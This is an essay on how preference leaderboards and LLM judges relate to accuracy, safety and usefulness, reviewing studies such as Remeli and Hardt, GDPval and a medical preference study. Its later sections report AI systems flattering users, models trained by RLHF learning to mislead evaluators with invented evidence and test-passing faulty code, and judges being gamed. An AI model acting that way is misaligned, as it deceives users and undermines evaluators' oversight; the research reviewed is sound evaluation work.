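### How a wide spread raises the correlation

Even a poor judge can tell a very strong model from a very weak one, so a ranking that includes both will look accurate. Suppose each model's preference score equals its true score plus an error with a standard deviation of 30 Elo points. If true scores and errors follow normal distributions, the agreement depends on how widely the true scores are spread:

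| Standard deviation of the true scores | Linear correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 150 points | 0.98 | 6% |
| 30 points | 0.71 | 25% |
| 15 points | 0.45 | 35% |

The judge is equally good in every row.

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well automatic rankings match human preferences when models are close in quality. Using 18 models from Chatbot Arena, they calculated Kendall's correlation only for pairs whose Arena scores differed by less than some limit, and then lowered the limit. They left out pairs with overlapping margins of error, since people hadn't clearly separated those models. With GPT-4o as the judge on one set of instructions, the correlation was about 0.75 for all pairs. It was about 0.25 lower for pairs around 40 points apart, which would mean that the share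 of pairs in the opposite order doubled from about 13% to 25%. Nearly all the judges they tested showed a sharp decline. Agreement among close pairs is therefore more useful to a reader choosing between two leading models, but papers rarely report it.

### Predicting human ratings without human votes

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, by Bora Kargi and David Salinas, describes a pipeline that uses a language model judge to estimate the score a new model would get from LMArena's visitors. The judge rates two answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity. It does this with the answers in both orders, and the pipeline averages the differences into a single gap $s$.

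The usual next step is to count any positive gap as a win and fit the Bradley–Terry model. With eight different judges, this gave rankings close to the human ranking of 55 models (Spearman correlations of 0.87 to 0.98), but the scores were off by 46 Elo points on average. Strong models scored too high and weak ones too low because a narrow win counted as much as a decisive one.

Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each win or loss with a probability, $\sigma(\beta s)$, and fitted $\beta$ to human votes. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a one-point gap ($s = 1$) counts as a 62% win and a four-point gap as an 88% win. To test the method, they held out one model at a time, fitted $\beta$ without human votes on that model, and compared the model's score from the judge's marks alone with its human score. The mean error fell to 17.9 points, while the order of the models hardly changed.

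Much of the gain seems to come from making the verdicts less extreme. In a separate test, counting every win as a 75% win, however large the gap, gave a mean error of 17.5 points. But the 75% figure was chosen after seeing which value worked best, which a user with a new model couldn't do.

The judges produced good rankings even though they often disagreed with individual voters. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed only 72–78% of the time. With about 900 comparisons per model, disagreements that don't favour particular models largely cancel out. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a judge's accuracy on single comparisons doesn't reliably predict how good its rankings are.

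An error of 18 points, the difference between a 50% and a 52.6% win rate, is small across a whole leaderboard but too large to tell the top models apart. The error was larger under less familiar conditions, averaging 25 points for models newer than the calibration data and 31 to 50 points, depending on the judge, on a French voting site. On that site, the rank correlation of one Qwen judge fell from 0.81 to 0.58 when it used probabilities instead of wins and losses. The size of the gap between the probabilities it gave two answers was only weakly related to which one people preferred.

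### What a match with human votes leaves unproved

A judge can match human rankings simply by sharing people's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

The human ranking is also an average that may fit few individuals. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites a study that fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each of 115 arena voters. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall one. Noise probably explains much of the low correlation, since one person casts far fewer votes than a crowd. The average correlation for the same voters was 0.43 with online Elo, so differences in taste alone can't explain the lower figure.

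Popularity with visitors may also be a poor guide to a particular skill. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what happens when a company makes a change. Among 11 models, the LMArena ranking matched the order of their scores on real changes in 60% of 55 pairs, and ranking by price matched it in 67%. This is weak evidence, because a random order would reach 60% about one time in five and the comparison with LMArena wasn't part of the original plan, but it is still a reason to test a model on the intended task before buying it.

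### Checking preferences against an answer key

Remeli and Hardt (ICML 2026) asked whether preferences recover the accuracy ranking when the judge doesn't have the answer key. They used five benchmarks: MMLU Pro (exam questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They turned multiple-choice questions into open ones for the comparisons but measured accuracy on the multiple-choice versions, so some of the disagreement between the two rankings may come from the change of format.

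The main experiment used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge. It picked one answer from each pair, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to its choices. For comparison, the same judge marked each answer on its own as correct, incorrect or not attempted, again without the key. The table shows how many model pairs each method put in the opposite order to the accuracy ranking. The figures for single marking on the first four benchmarks are conversions from the published correlations.

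| Benchmark | Models | Comparisons | Wrong order, pairwise | Wrong order, single marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 12 | 30,000 | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 5,000 | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 100,000 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| BBH | 13 | 115,000 | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 10,000 | 20% | 38.2% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the preference ranking is close to the accuracy ranking. On MMLU Pro, for example, the two rankings disagree on 4 of 66 pairs (6%). These are strong results for a judge that never saw a correct answer, and on GSM8K and BBH the researchers collected only about 20–30% of the possible comparisons. But single marking did slightly better on all four benchmarks and needed fewer calls to the judge, so only the SimpleQA results support comparing answers in pairs.

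The study's conference abstract gives a Spearman correlation above 0.9 without mentioning an exception. That can't be true of SimpleQA with this judge, because Spearman's correlation is at most 0.87 when 11 of 55 pairs are in the wrong order. The conference slides state that Kendall's correlation is above 0.79 on all benchmarks, but 0.79 is roughly the average of the five. The paper's appendix gives 0.56 for SimpleQA, which corresponds to 12 wrong pairs rather than 11.

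### When the judge doesn't know the answers

gpt-oss-20b answers only 4.9% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, fewer than any of the models it ranked. The other judges show how much the result depends on the judge:

| Judge | Its own accuracy on SimpleQA | Wrong order, pairwise | Wrong order, single marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
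| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

Pairwise comparison did better for three of the four weak judges, though only slightly for gpt-oss-120b. It didn't make every weak judge useful, because with only 11 models, putting 38% or 42% of pairs in the wrong order isn't clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

A weak judge struggles to grade single answers partly because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge that knows almost nothing about a subject can therefore give the best model little credit for its correct answers. When comparing two answers, the judge only has to recognize which is more plausible.

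phi-4 failed for a more specific reason. The accuracy ranking counted only questions that a model attempted, but phi-4 marked 77% of refusals as incorrect. This lowered the rank of models that often declined to answer, especially Claude models. For the pairwise ranking, the researchers had removed every pair with an unattempted answer, so part of its advantage over phi-4's single marks comes from an easier task.

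gemma-3-27b-it is the weak judge for which single marking worked better, but not because it was good at marking. It called 91% of attempted answers correct. However, it rejected 7.6–21.6% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2–2.2% of those from the three most accurate. The few rejections were enough to put the models in roughly the right order. Nobody could have known this without the answer key, so the result gives evaluators no way to pick such a judge in advance.

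Gao and colleagues found a similar advantage for comparisons when they used Chatbot Arena's human ranking as the standard. When Llama 3.1 70B judged answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.93 for comparisons and 0.69 for averaged single scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, single scores did slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.94. Smaller judges gave most answers nearly the same score, so the averages differed little. Comparing pairs is thus most useful when evaluators suspect that their judge is weak.

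### Why the order survives

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong. The ranking still follows accuracy, and a little algebra shows why this is possible.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the accuracies of models A and B. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer with probability $q$ when only one answer is correct, and otherwise flips a coin. The share of questions that only A gets right, minus the share that only B gets right, is always $a-b$. A's win rate is therefore

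$$\tfrac12+\left(q-\tfrac12\right)(a-b).$$

If A is right 70% of the time, B is right 60% of the time and $q$ is 80%, A wins 53% of the comparisons, which gives it a lead of 21 Elo points. The coin flips shrink the lead but don't reverse it, so with enough comparisons any judge with $q$ above one half would rank the models correctly.

Real judges don't choose at random on the non-discriminative pairs, which make up 58% of the total. If this judge picks B, the less accurate model, in a little over 55% of them, B ranks first. The more accurate model therefore stays first only if whatever decides these pairs doesn't strongly favour B.

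Remeli and Hardt found that preferences between two correct or two incorrect answers favoured the more accurate model. Rankings fitted to these non-discriminative pairs alone put about 16% of model pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 10% for rankings fitted to all the comparisons. Using only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct reduced the share in the wrong order from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH.

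### Text that repeats after the answer

Remeli and Hardt traced part of this pattern to *echo*, in which a model gives its final answer and then keeps generating text. It may repeat the last sentence or invent new questions and answer them. Another language model flagged echo in 65% of the BBH answers. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In 47% of the non-discriminative pairs, exactly one of the two answers contained echo.

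One experiment tested whether echo, meaning repetition of the question and answer, affects the judge's choice. It took 500 pairs of BBH answers without echo and added it to one answer by appending the question and answer three more times. The judge, o3, chose answer A 65% of the time before the change, 29% when A had the echo, and 81% when B had it. Echo had much less effect when the judge could choose by correctness. In the 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the effect was only 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

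The experiment shows that echo changes o3's choices. It doesn't measure how much echo contributed to the rankings, which came from a different judge. Echo was a useful cue here because the weaker models produced more of it. If every model on a leaderboard stops before producing echo, judges have to use some other cue on these pairs, and that cue may be unrelated to accuracy.

Correcting for the judge's preferences for length, formatting and its own model family made the rankings agree only slightly better with accuracy. But on open-ended instructions, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that correcting for length more than halved the number of model pairs that the judge and humans ranked in opposite order. Style may matter less when the judge is looking for one definite answer.

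### How far the result extends

Remeli and Hardt removed models until no two had accuracies within one percentage point of each other. This excluded 13–29% of the models and made agreement easier. In an appendix, they put the close models back for GSM8K, which raised the number of models from 27 to 41 and the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 250,000. Kendall's correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.82, so about 9% of the pairs were in the wrong order instead of 7.4%.

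The filter therefore didn't create the main result. But the appendix doesn't show that preferences can rank close models correctly, because most of the added pairs aren't close. If each of the 14 restored models had two close neighbours, those 28 pairs would be about 3% of the 820 pairs among the 41 models, and even random guesses about them would hardly change the overall figure.

The formula above suggests that models with similar accuracy are much harder to rank. With $q$ at 80%, an accuracy gap of one point gives the better model a win rate of 50.3%. A preference for the other model in just 50.6% of the non-discriminative pairs would reverse the order. The accuracy ranking is also unreliable for a gap this small, since one point on GPQA Diamond's 126 questions is about one question.

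The judge's instructions also limit what the result means. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge which answer it was more confident was correct, while Arena's visitors vote for the answer they prefer and may care more about tone or effort than correctness. The study covers only questions with checkable answers, and no developer had trained a model to win these comparisons.

### Studies that found weaker agreement

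Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the scores of eight leading models on four benchmarks. Arena-Hard, which uses a language model judge, had a linear correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard correlated much less with two benchmarks that mainly use answer keys, at 0.51 for LiveBench and 0.40 for HELM. The eight models were close in quality, but that can't fully explain the lower correlations, because LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other on the same models. With so few models, though, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a milder difference, with similar trends but some models noticeably stronger on one benchmark than on the other.

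A newer study is more informative because it also looked at individual benchmarks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model. People then compared the assistants on questions of their own. The human ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the models' overall progress on 12 benchmarks, but the separate benchmarks differed widely:

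| Benchmark | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| WildBench, chat answers with a language model judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard, chat answers with a language model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With ten models, a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be chance, so the last two rows show no relationship in either direction.

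The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth with human voters. It had learned to reason at great length, but the voting site allowed at most 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, per answer, while the benchmarks allowed many more. It reached the limit before finishing its reasoning in 8.6% of its answers on the site, which partly explains its low rank. Voters also tended to prefer longer answers, choosing the longer one in 72% of decisive votes. After the agents trained their assistants further on people's votes, the correlation between benchmark progress and human ranking fell from about 0.7 to 0.3.

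These findings don't directly contradict Remeli and Hardt, who measured preferences and accuracy on the same questions. The other studies compared preferences on one set of questions with accuracy on another. Only 12% of the questions that Huang, Wang and colleagues could sort by subject were about mathematics, and few visitors probably asked anything as hard as a competition problem. Even if voters had always picked the correct answer, the ranking might not have matched the order of AIME scores.

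Levtsov and Ustalov used the same examples for both rankings and still found large differences. In their toxicity data, where the comparison rule favoured models with extreme outputs, the Bradley–Terry ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.23 with accuracy. When they rounded every output to yes or no, the correlation rose to 0.93. They also added long random strings to 5% of the outputs of some text-generating models. Those models dropped to near the bottom on two standard error measures but kept their places in the pairwise ranking, which counts every lost comparison equally. A pairwise ranking can therefore agree well with accuracy and still miss a model's rare but serious failures.

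An experiment by Feuer and colleagues is harder to reconcile with Remeli and Hardt's results. They took a model's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts and changed one important fact in each answer, which lowered the model's score by only 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and giving them a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was fairly weak, and a long answer with one error can still be better than the answer it is compared with. Even so, if the judge's scores depended mainly on correctness, sarcasm shouldn't have lowered them seven times as much as a false statement.

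The judge in this experiment gave an overall preference and verdicts on style, correctness and three other qualities, whereas Remeli and Hardt's judges decided only which answer was more likely to be correct. Researchers could test how much that difference matters by giving Remeli and Hardt's judges the same pairs again and asking which answer they prefer.

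## What does a high rank show about how a model behaves?

Judges usually choose a high-ranked model's outputs over its opponents'. Leaderboard readers often go much further and infer that the model is good, could replace a professional, is the best choice for their own work, or is safe. A high rank is decent evidence for some of these conclusions and almost no evidence for the rest.

### Better than the others, better than the reference

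The top-ranked model may still be bad, and the scores don't show how often judges reject both answers. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, 129 of the 1,291 valid votes were for "both are bad", which Huang and colleagues counted as ties, as Arena does. Leaderboards could easily fix this by publishing the share of rejected answers next to the scores.

Comparing models with a professional helps, but a loss to the professional can mean very different things. Patwardhan and colleagues used GDPval's win rates to estimate how much time a model could save. In one scenario, a professional gives the task to the model, reviews the result and does the whole task again if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes time $M$, the review takes $R$, the task takes a human $H$ and the win rate is $w$, the average time per task is

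$$M + R + (1-w)H.$$

The task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an output took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%. A professional who reviewed every GPT-5 output and did the task themselves in the other 61.0% of cases would take 360 minutes on average, working 1.12 times as fast as without the model.

The formula treats every loss as useless work, but when other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A professional who redid only those would redo about 18% of all tasks (0.61 × 0.29) and spend an average of 185 minutes per task, which is 2.2 times as fast. This estimate is probably too generous, since work that is "acceptable but subpar" may still need corrections. Still, the same win rate is compatible with saving a tenth of the time or more than half of it, so an employer also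 needs to know what share of the outputs is usable.

### The mix of qualities behind one score

Claude Opus 4.1 came first on GDPval in 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it excelled in appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled in accuracy, which includes following instructions and calculating correctly. When Claude lost to the professional, the most common reason the experts wrote down was that it hadn't followed the instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A buyer who can fix a layout but has no time to check the figures might reasonably choose GPT-5, even though it ranked lower.

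The results also depended on the type of file. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) lists the win rates:

| File type | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. For someone who produces only plain text and spreadsheets, the figures for those two formats would put GPT-5 ahead if plain text made up more than about 53% of the work.

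The Decoder suggests that neat formatting raises scores even when the content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. This is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks tend to come from different occupations from the other tasks. Plain text is also a small part of the benchmark, since PDFs, Excel files and the "other" category make up over 80% of the deliverables, so the 8-point difference on plain text could be due to chance.

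A separate experiment gives better evidence that appearance matters, because only GPT-5's instructions changed. The new prompt included instructions to convert files to images and check for cut-off text, overlapping graphics and similar faults. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled over half of GPT-5's PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points, although its knowledge of law or accounting had not changed. The prompt also included instructions to check for correctness, so formatting may not explain the whole increase.

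Chatbot Arena's scores also reflect some skills more than others. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduced a large set of benchmark results to eight underlying skills and compared them with the Arena scores of 13 models. The average of the eight skills correlated with the Arena scores, but factual precision and graduate-level reasoning were only weakly related to them. The paper attributes this to voters favouring fluency, brevity and apparent confidence. The preference for brevity is doubtful, since voters in *RSI Arena* usually chose the longer answer.

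### Rare but serious harm

Suppose model A gives a slightly better answer than model B on 99% of tasks and a dangerous answer on the remaining 1%, while B never gives a dangerous answer. If judges always notice the difference, A wins 99% of the comparisons and ranks about 800 Elo points above B, even though A gives 10,000 dangerous answers over a million tasks.

Whether A is the better choice depends on how bad the dangerous answers are. If each small improvement is worth 1 and each dangerous answer costs $h$, A is better only when

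$$0.99 > 0.01\,h,$$

or when $h$ is below 99. A win rate in effect sets $h$ to 1. For a wrong drug dose, $h$ could easily be in the thousands.

Real models are rarely so far apart. Suppose instead that A wins 60% of the comparisons in which it isn't dangerous and loses all the others:

| A's rate of dangerous answers | A's win rate | A's lead, in Elo points | Dangerous answers per million tasks |
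|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 70 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 59.9% | 70 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 59.4% | 66 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 57.0% | 49 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 54.0% | 28 | 100,000 |

If one in every hundred of A's answers is dangerous, A loses only 4 points. That is within the 5-point margin of error for Arena's leading model, so the problem could go unnoticed even on a very large leaderboard. A would stay ahead of B until one in six of its answers was dangerous.

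In GDPval, experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, and these losses make up nearly 2% of all its deliverables. GPT-5's win rate would have been the same if those deliverables had been merely subpar.

An absolute failure rate, the share of outputs that fail a stated standard, shows the difference directly, but measuring a low rate takes many outputs. If evaluators find no failures in $n$ independent outputs, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that fewer than one output in 1,000 is dangerous therefore takes about 3,000 outputs with no failures. Evaluators can find problems sooner by choosing the prompts most likely to cause them, but the measured failure rate then applies to those prompts, not to ordinary use.

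The judge also has to recognise a failure for it to lower a model's rank. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language model judges were unreliable at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting overt harm such as violence. Bad financial advice can look like good advice, so a model that gives it may not lose the comparison.

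### Doctors' preferences and doctors' safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) measured both preferences and failures in answers to medical questions. It analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several written criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The study counts a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure, because it meant that the answer was misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable.

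The table shows five of the 12 models for which the study gives results, in order of preference:

| Model | Bradley–Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS came first in preference and also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of all 12 models. Across the 12, the correlation between the preference score and the harmlessness failure rate is −0.06, so the ranking is almost useless for predicting which models fail more often. One of the study's figures gives a correlation of −0.61, which doesn't fit the published table.

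Elhassan and colleagues warn against comparing the models' failure rates directly, because the models didn't all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret images of heart recordings, a task on which 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. This can't explain the result for GPT-OSS, which had the most failures on both criteria among the seven models without image tasks. Its text questions may have been harder. Even so, a buyer who knew only that it ranked first would have no reason to suspect that nearly one in five of its harmlessness ratings was a failure.

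The study also found that an answer's length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than their own ratings of its harmlessness and accuracy did. This shows that even experts who can recognise an unsafe answer don't necessarily give safety the most weight when asked which answer is better overall. It doesn't prove that the clinicians chose badly, since clarity and completeness matter in medicine too.

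### Flattery wins votes

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that OpenAI withdrew because it was sycophantic. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which can favour agreeable answers. Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. The episode shows that a model can pass a preference test while getting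 worse in a way its developer considers serious enough to withdraw it. It doesn't prove that the votes caused the sycophancy, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI presents the role of the votes as an early assessment.

Three experiments with 2,405 people have since isolated the effect of flattery (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*). In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people would consider them at fault. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of the participants got replies that took their side and the others got replies that didn't.

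Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also became 25–62% more convinced that they were right and 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other person in the conflict did not rate the advice. A preference ranking likewise omits the views of people who are affected by an answer but don't judge it.

In these experiments the alternative to flattery was disapproval, so some participants may have disliked criticism rather than liked flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In the study, 500 people talked to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of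 the time, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to cite objective advice.

Harm from a preferred response can also appear after the vote. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, participants consistently found conversations with a sycophantic chatbot more helpful than those with a neutral one. Yet reported satisfaction with real-life social interactions was slightly lower with the sycophantic chatbot, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 with the neutral one. The effect is small, but a vote at the end of each conversation would have favored the sycophantic chatbot.

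### Wrong answers can persuade

A judge who doesn't know the right answer may choose the more convincing one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how quickly people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In some groups the assistant always argued for the correct answer, and in others always for the wrong one.

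| Did participants learn the correct answers? | Persuaded by an assistant with a correct record | Persuaded by an assistant with a wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant was at least as persuasive as the always-right one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Across the four experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

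The questions were deliberately hard. Students who answered them without help were right only 47% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a wrong answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also see a second answer, which these participants did not, and it may expose a mistake in the first. But the site doesn't tell visitors which answer was correct, so they can't learn from their votes which kinds of answer to distrust.

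### When models are selected or trained to win

All of this gets worse when developers use preferences to choose or train a model, because the process rewards anything that wins votes.

Suppose a company has 10 candidate models. Each one's preference score is its true quality plus an appeal that is unrelated to quality, such as charm. Both vary among the candidates with a standard deviation of 30 Elo points. The company releases the model with the highest score. On average, its score is 65 points above the mean of the candidates, but its quality is only 33 points above. In general, the share of the gain that is real is

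$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_a^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of quality and appeal. More votes don't change this, because the judges really do prefer the more appealing model. Selection still improves quality here, by half as much as the scores suggest.

Training a model to raise its score can give worse results than using the score to choose among existing candidates, because training creates new behaviour and tends to reinforce whatever raises the score most easily. If it is easier to make a wrong answer convincing than to correct it, the score may rise without any improvement in correctness.

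Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this in two small models. They trained a model to answer questions about long texts and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs on 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The error rates are the share of outputs that the evaluators judged wrongly:

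| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, based on two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on ratings of similar arguments, evaluators judging its answers did worse than chance. It had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators had little time. Stronger models may know the right answer more often, but they may also be better at defending a wrong one.

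Feuer and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows how the training changed their scores on tests with known answers and on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges:

| Earlier training data | World knowledge | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
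| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Preference training made the models slightly safer, but the Magpie version also lost some of its knowledge. Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would conclude that this version had become twice as good.

In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the ten AI agents had three more days to improve their assistants using people's votes. Eight of the assistants moved closer in score to the reference model, NVIDIA's own assistant, even after a correction for length and formatting. Their benchmark results hardly changed, and the changes in the two measures were uncorrelated, though ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The assistant that gained the most went from 207 points behind the reference to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Some of that added length probably improved the answers, since 61 tokens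 is only a few sentences.

Another assistant became more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on StrongREJECT, which measures this, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' original instructions didn't mention safety, and the ordinary votes gave them little reason to protect it. All ten agents had both the votes and the extra time, so the experiment can't show which of the two caused the changes.

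Automated judges are even easier to game, because a developer can query them as often as necessary to find out which outputs win. People have already gamed them with text designed to win the comparison instead of answering the question. A high rank from an automated judge is therefore weaker evidence when the developer had access to that judge, or a similar one, during training.

### When preference is the best evidence

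Remeli and Hardt found that preference rankings can closely follow accuracy when judges look for a correct answer and nobody has trained the models to win comparisons. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users on typical queries, rather than how models perform in sustained, consequential tasks.

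For some qualities, people's preferences are the most direct evidence. An answer key can't establish whether a letter of condolence is tactful, an explanation makes sense to a beginner or a joke is funny. Asking the people who will read the text is better than counting its words or checking it against one approved version. Even the preference for the sycophantic chatbot accurately showed which chatbot made people feel understood, though it wasn't evidence of good advice.

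Preferences are most trustworthy when the judge can see what matters at the time of the vote and will bear the consequences. Users meet both conditions when they choose between two summaries of their own notes, but neither when they choose between two accounts of a quarrel with their sister.

People also want different things. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI pointed out that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. A single ranking has the same limitation, because a large minority may dislike the most popular tone.

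Narrower questions can make preferences more informative. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for example to flatter them. Six people compared eight models, and the resulting Elo scores correlated strongly with the automated failure rates. For sycophancy the correlation was −0.88, so people preferred the models that flattered less. The sycophancy experiments found the opposite, perhaps because PersistBench's annotators were assessing chatbots and not seeking advice about their own lives. The result is encouraging but not strong, because it is based on only 150 ratings.

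Asking a judge for several verdicts at once may not separate the qualities being judged. When Feuer and colleagues asked four language model judges for an overall preference and a preference on each of five specific qualities, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. The judges may have based their overall preference on style, or they may have formed an overall impression first and repeated it under "style". Asking each question in a separate prompt would make one answer less likely to influence another.

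### Separate scores for separate qualities

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in 2022 by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, reported separate Elo scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help and compared how useful its replies were. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful replies and compared how harmful the replies were. An assistant that refuses every request would do well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness, and a single score averaging the two could hide this.

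Separate Elo scores show the trade-off, but both only compare models with each other, so evaluators need a written standard to say how often a model fails. The medical study by Elhassan and colleagues used such a standard and also collected preferences, so it reports both how popular a model is and how often clinicians found it harmful.

Elhassan and colleagues also combine the two measurements in an adjusted ranking. They reverse a clinician's vote if the clinician rated the other answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. This stops an unsafe answer from winning on style, but it brings back the problem of rare harm because each reversed vote counts as one loss, whether the preferred answer was slightly less accurate or could have killed the patient.

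It would be simpler to set a limit on failures and use preferences only to rank the models that meet it. With a 10% limit on harmlessness failures, four of the study's 12 models would remain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would come first instead of GPT-OSS. A hospital would want a much stricter limit, and none of the 12 models would meet a 1% limit.
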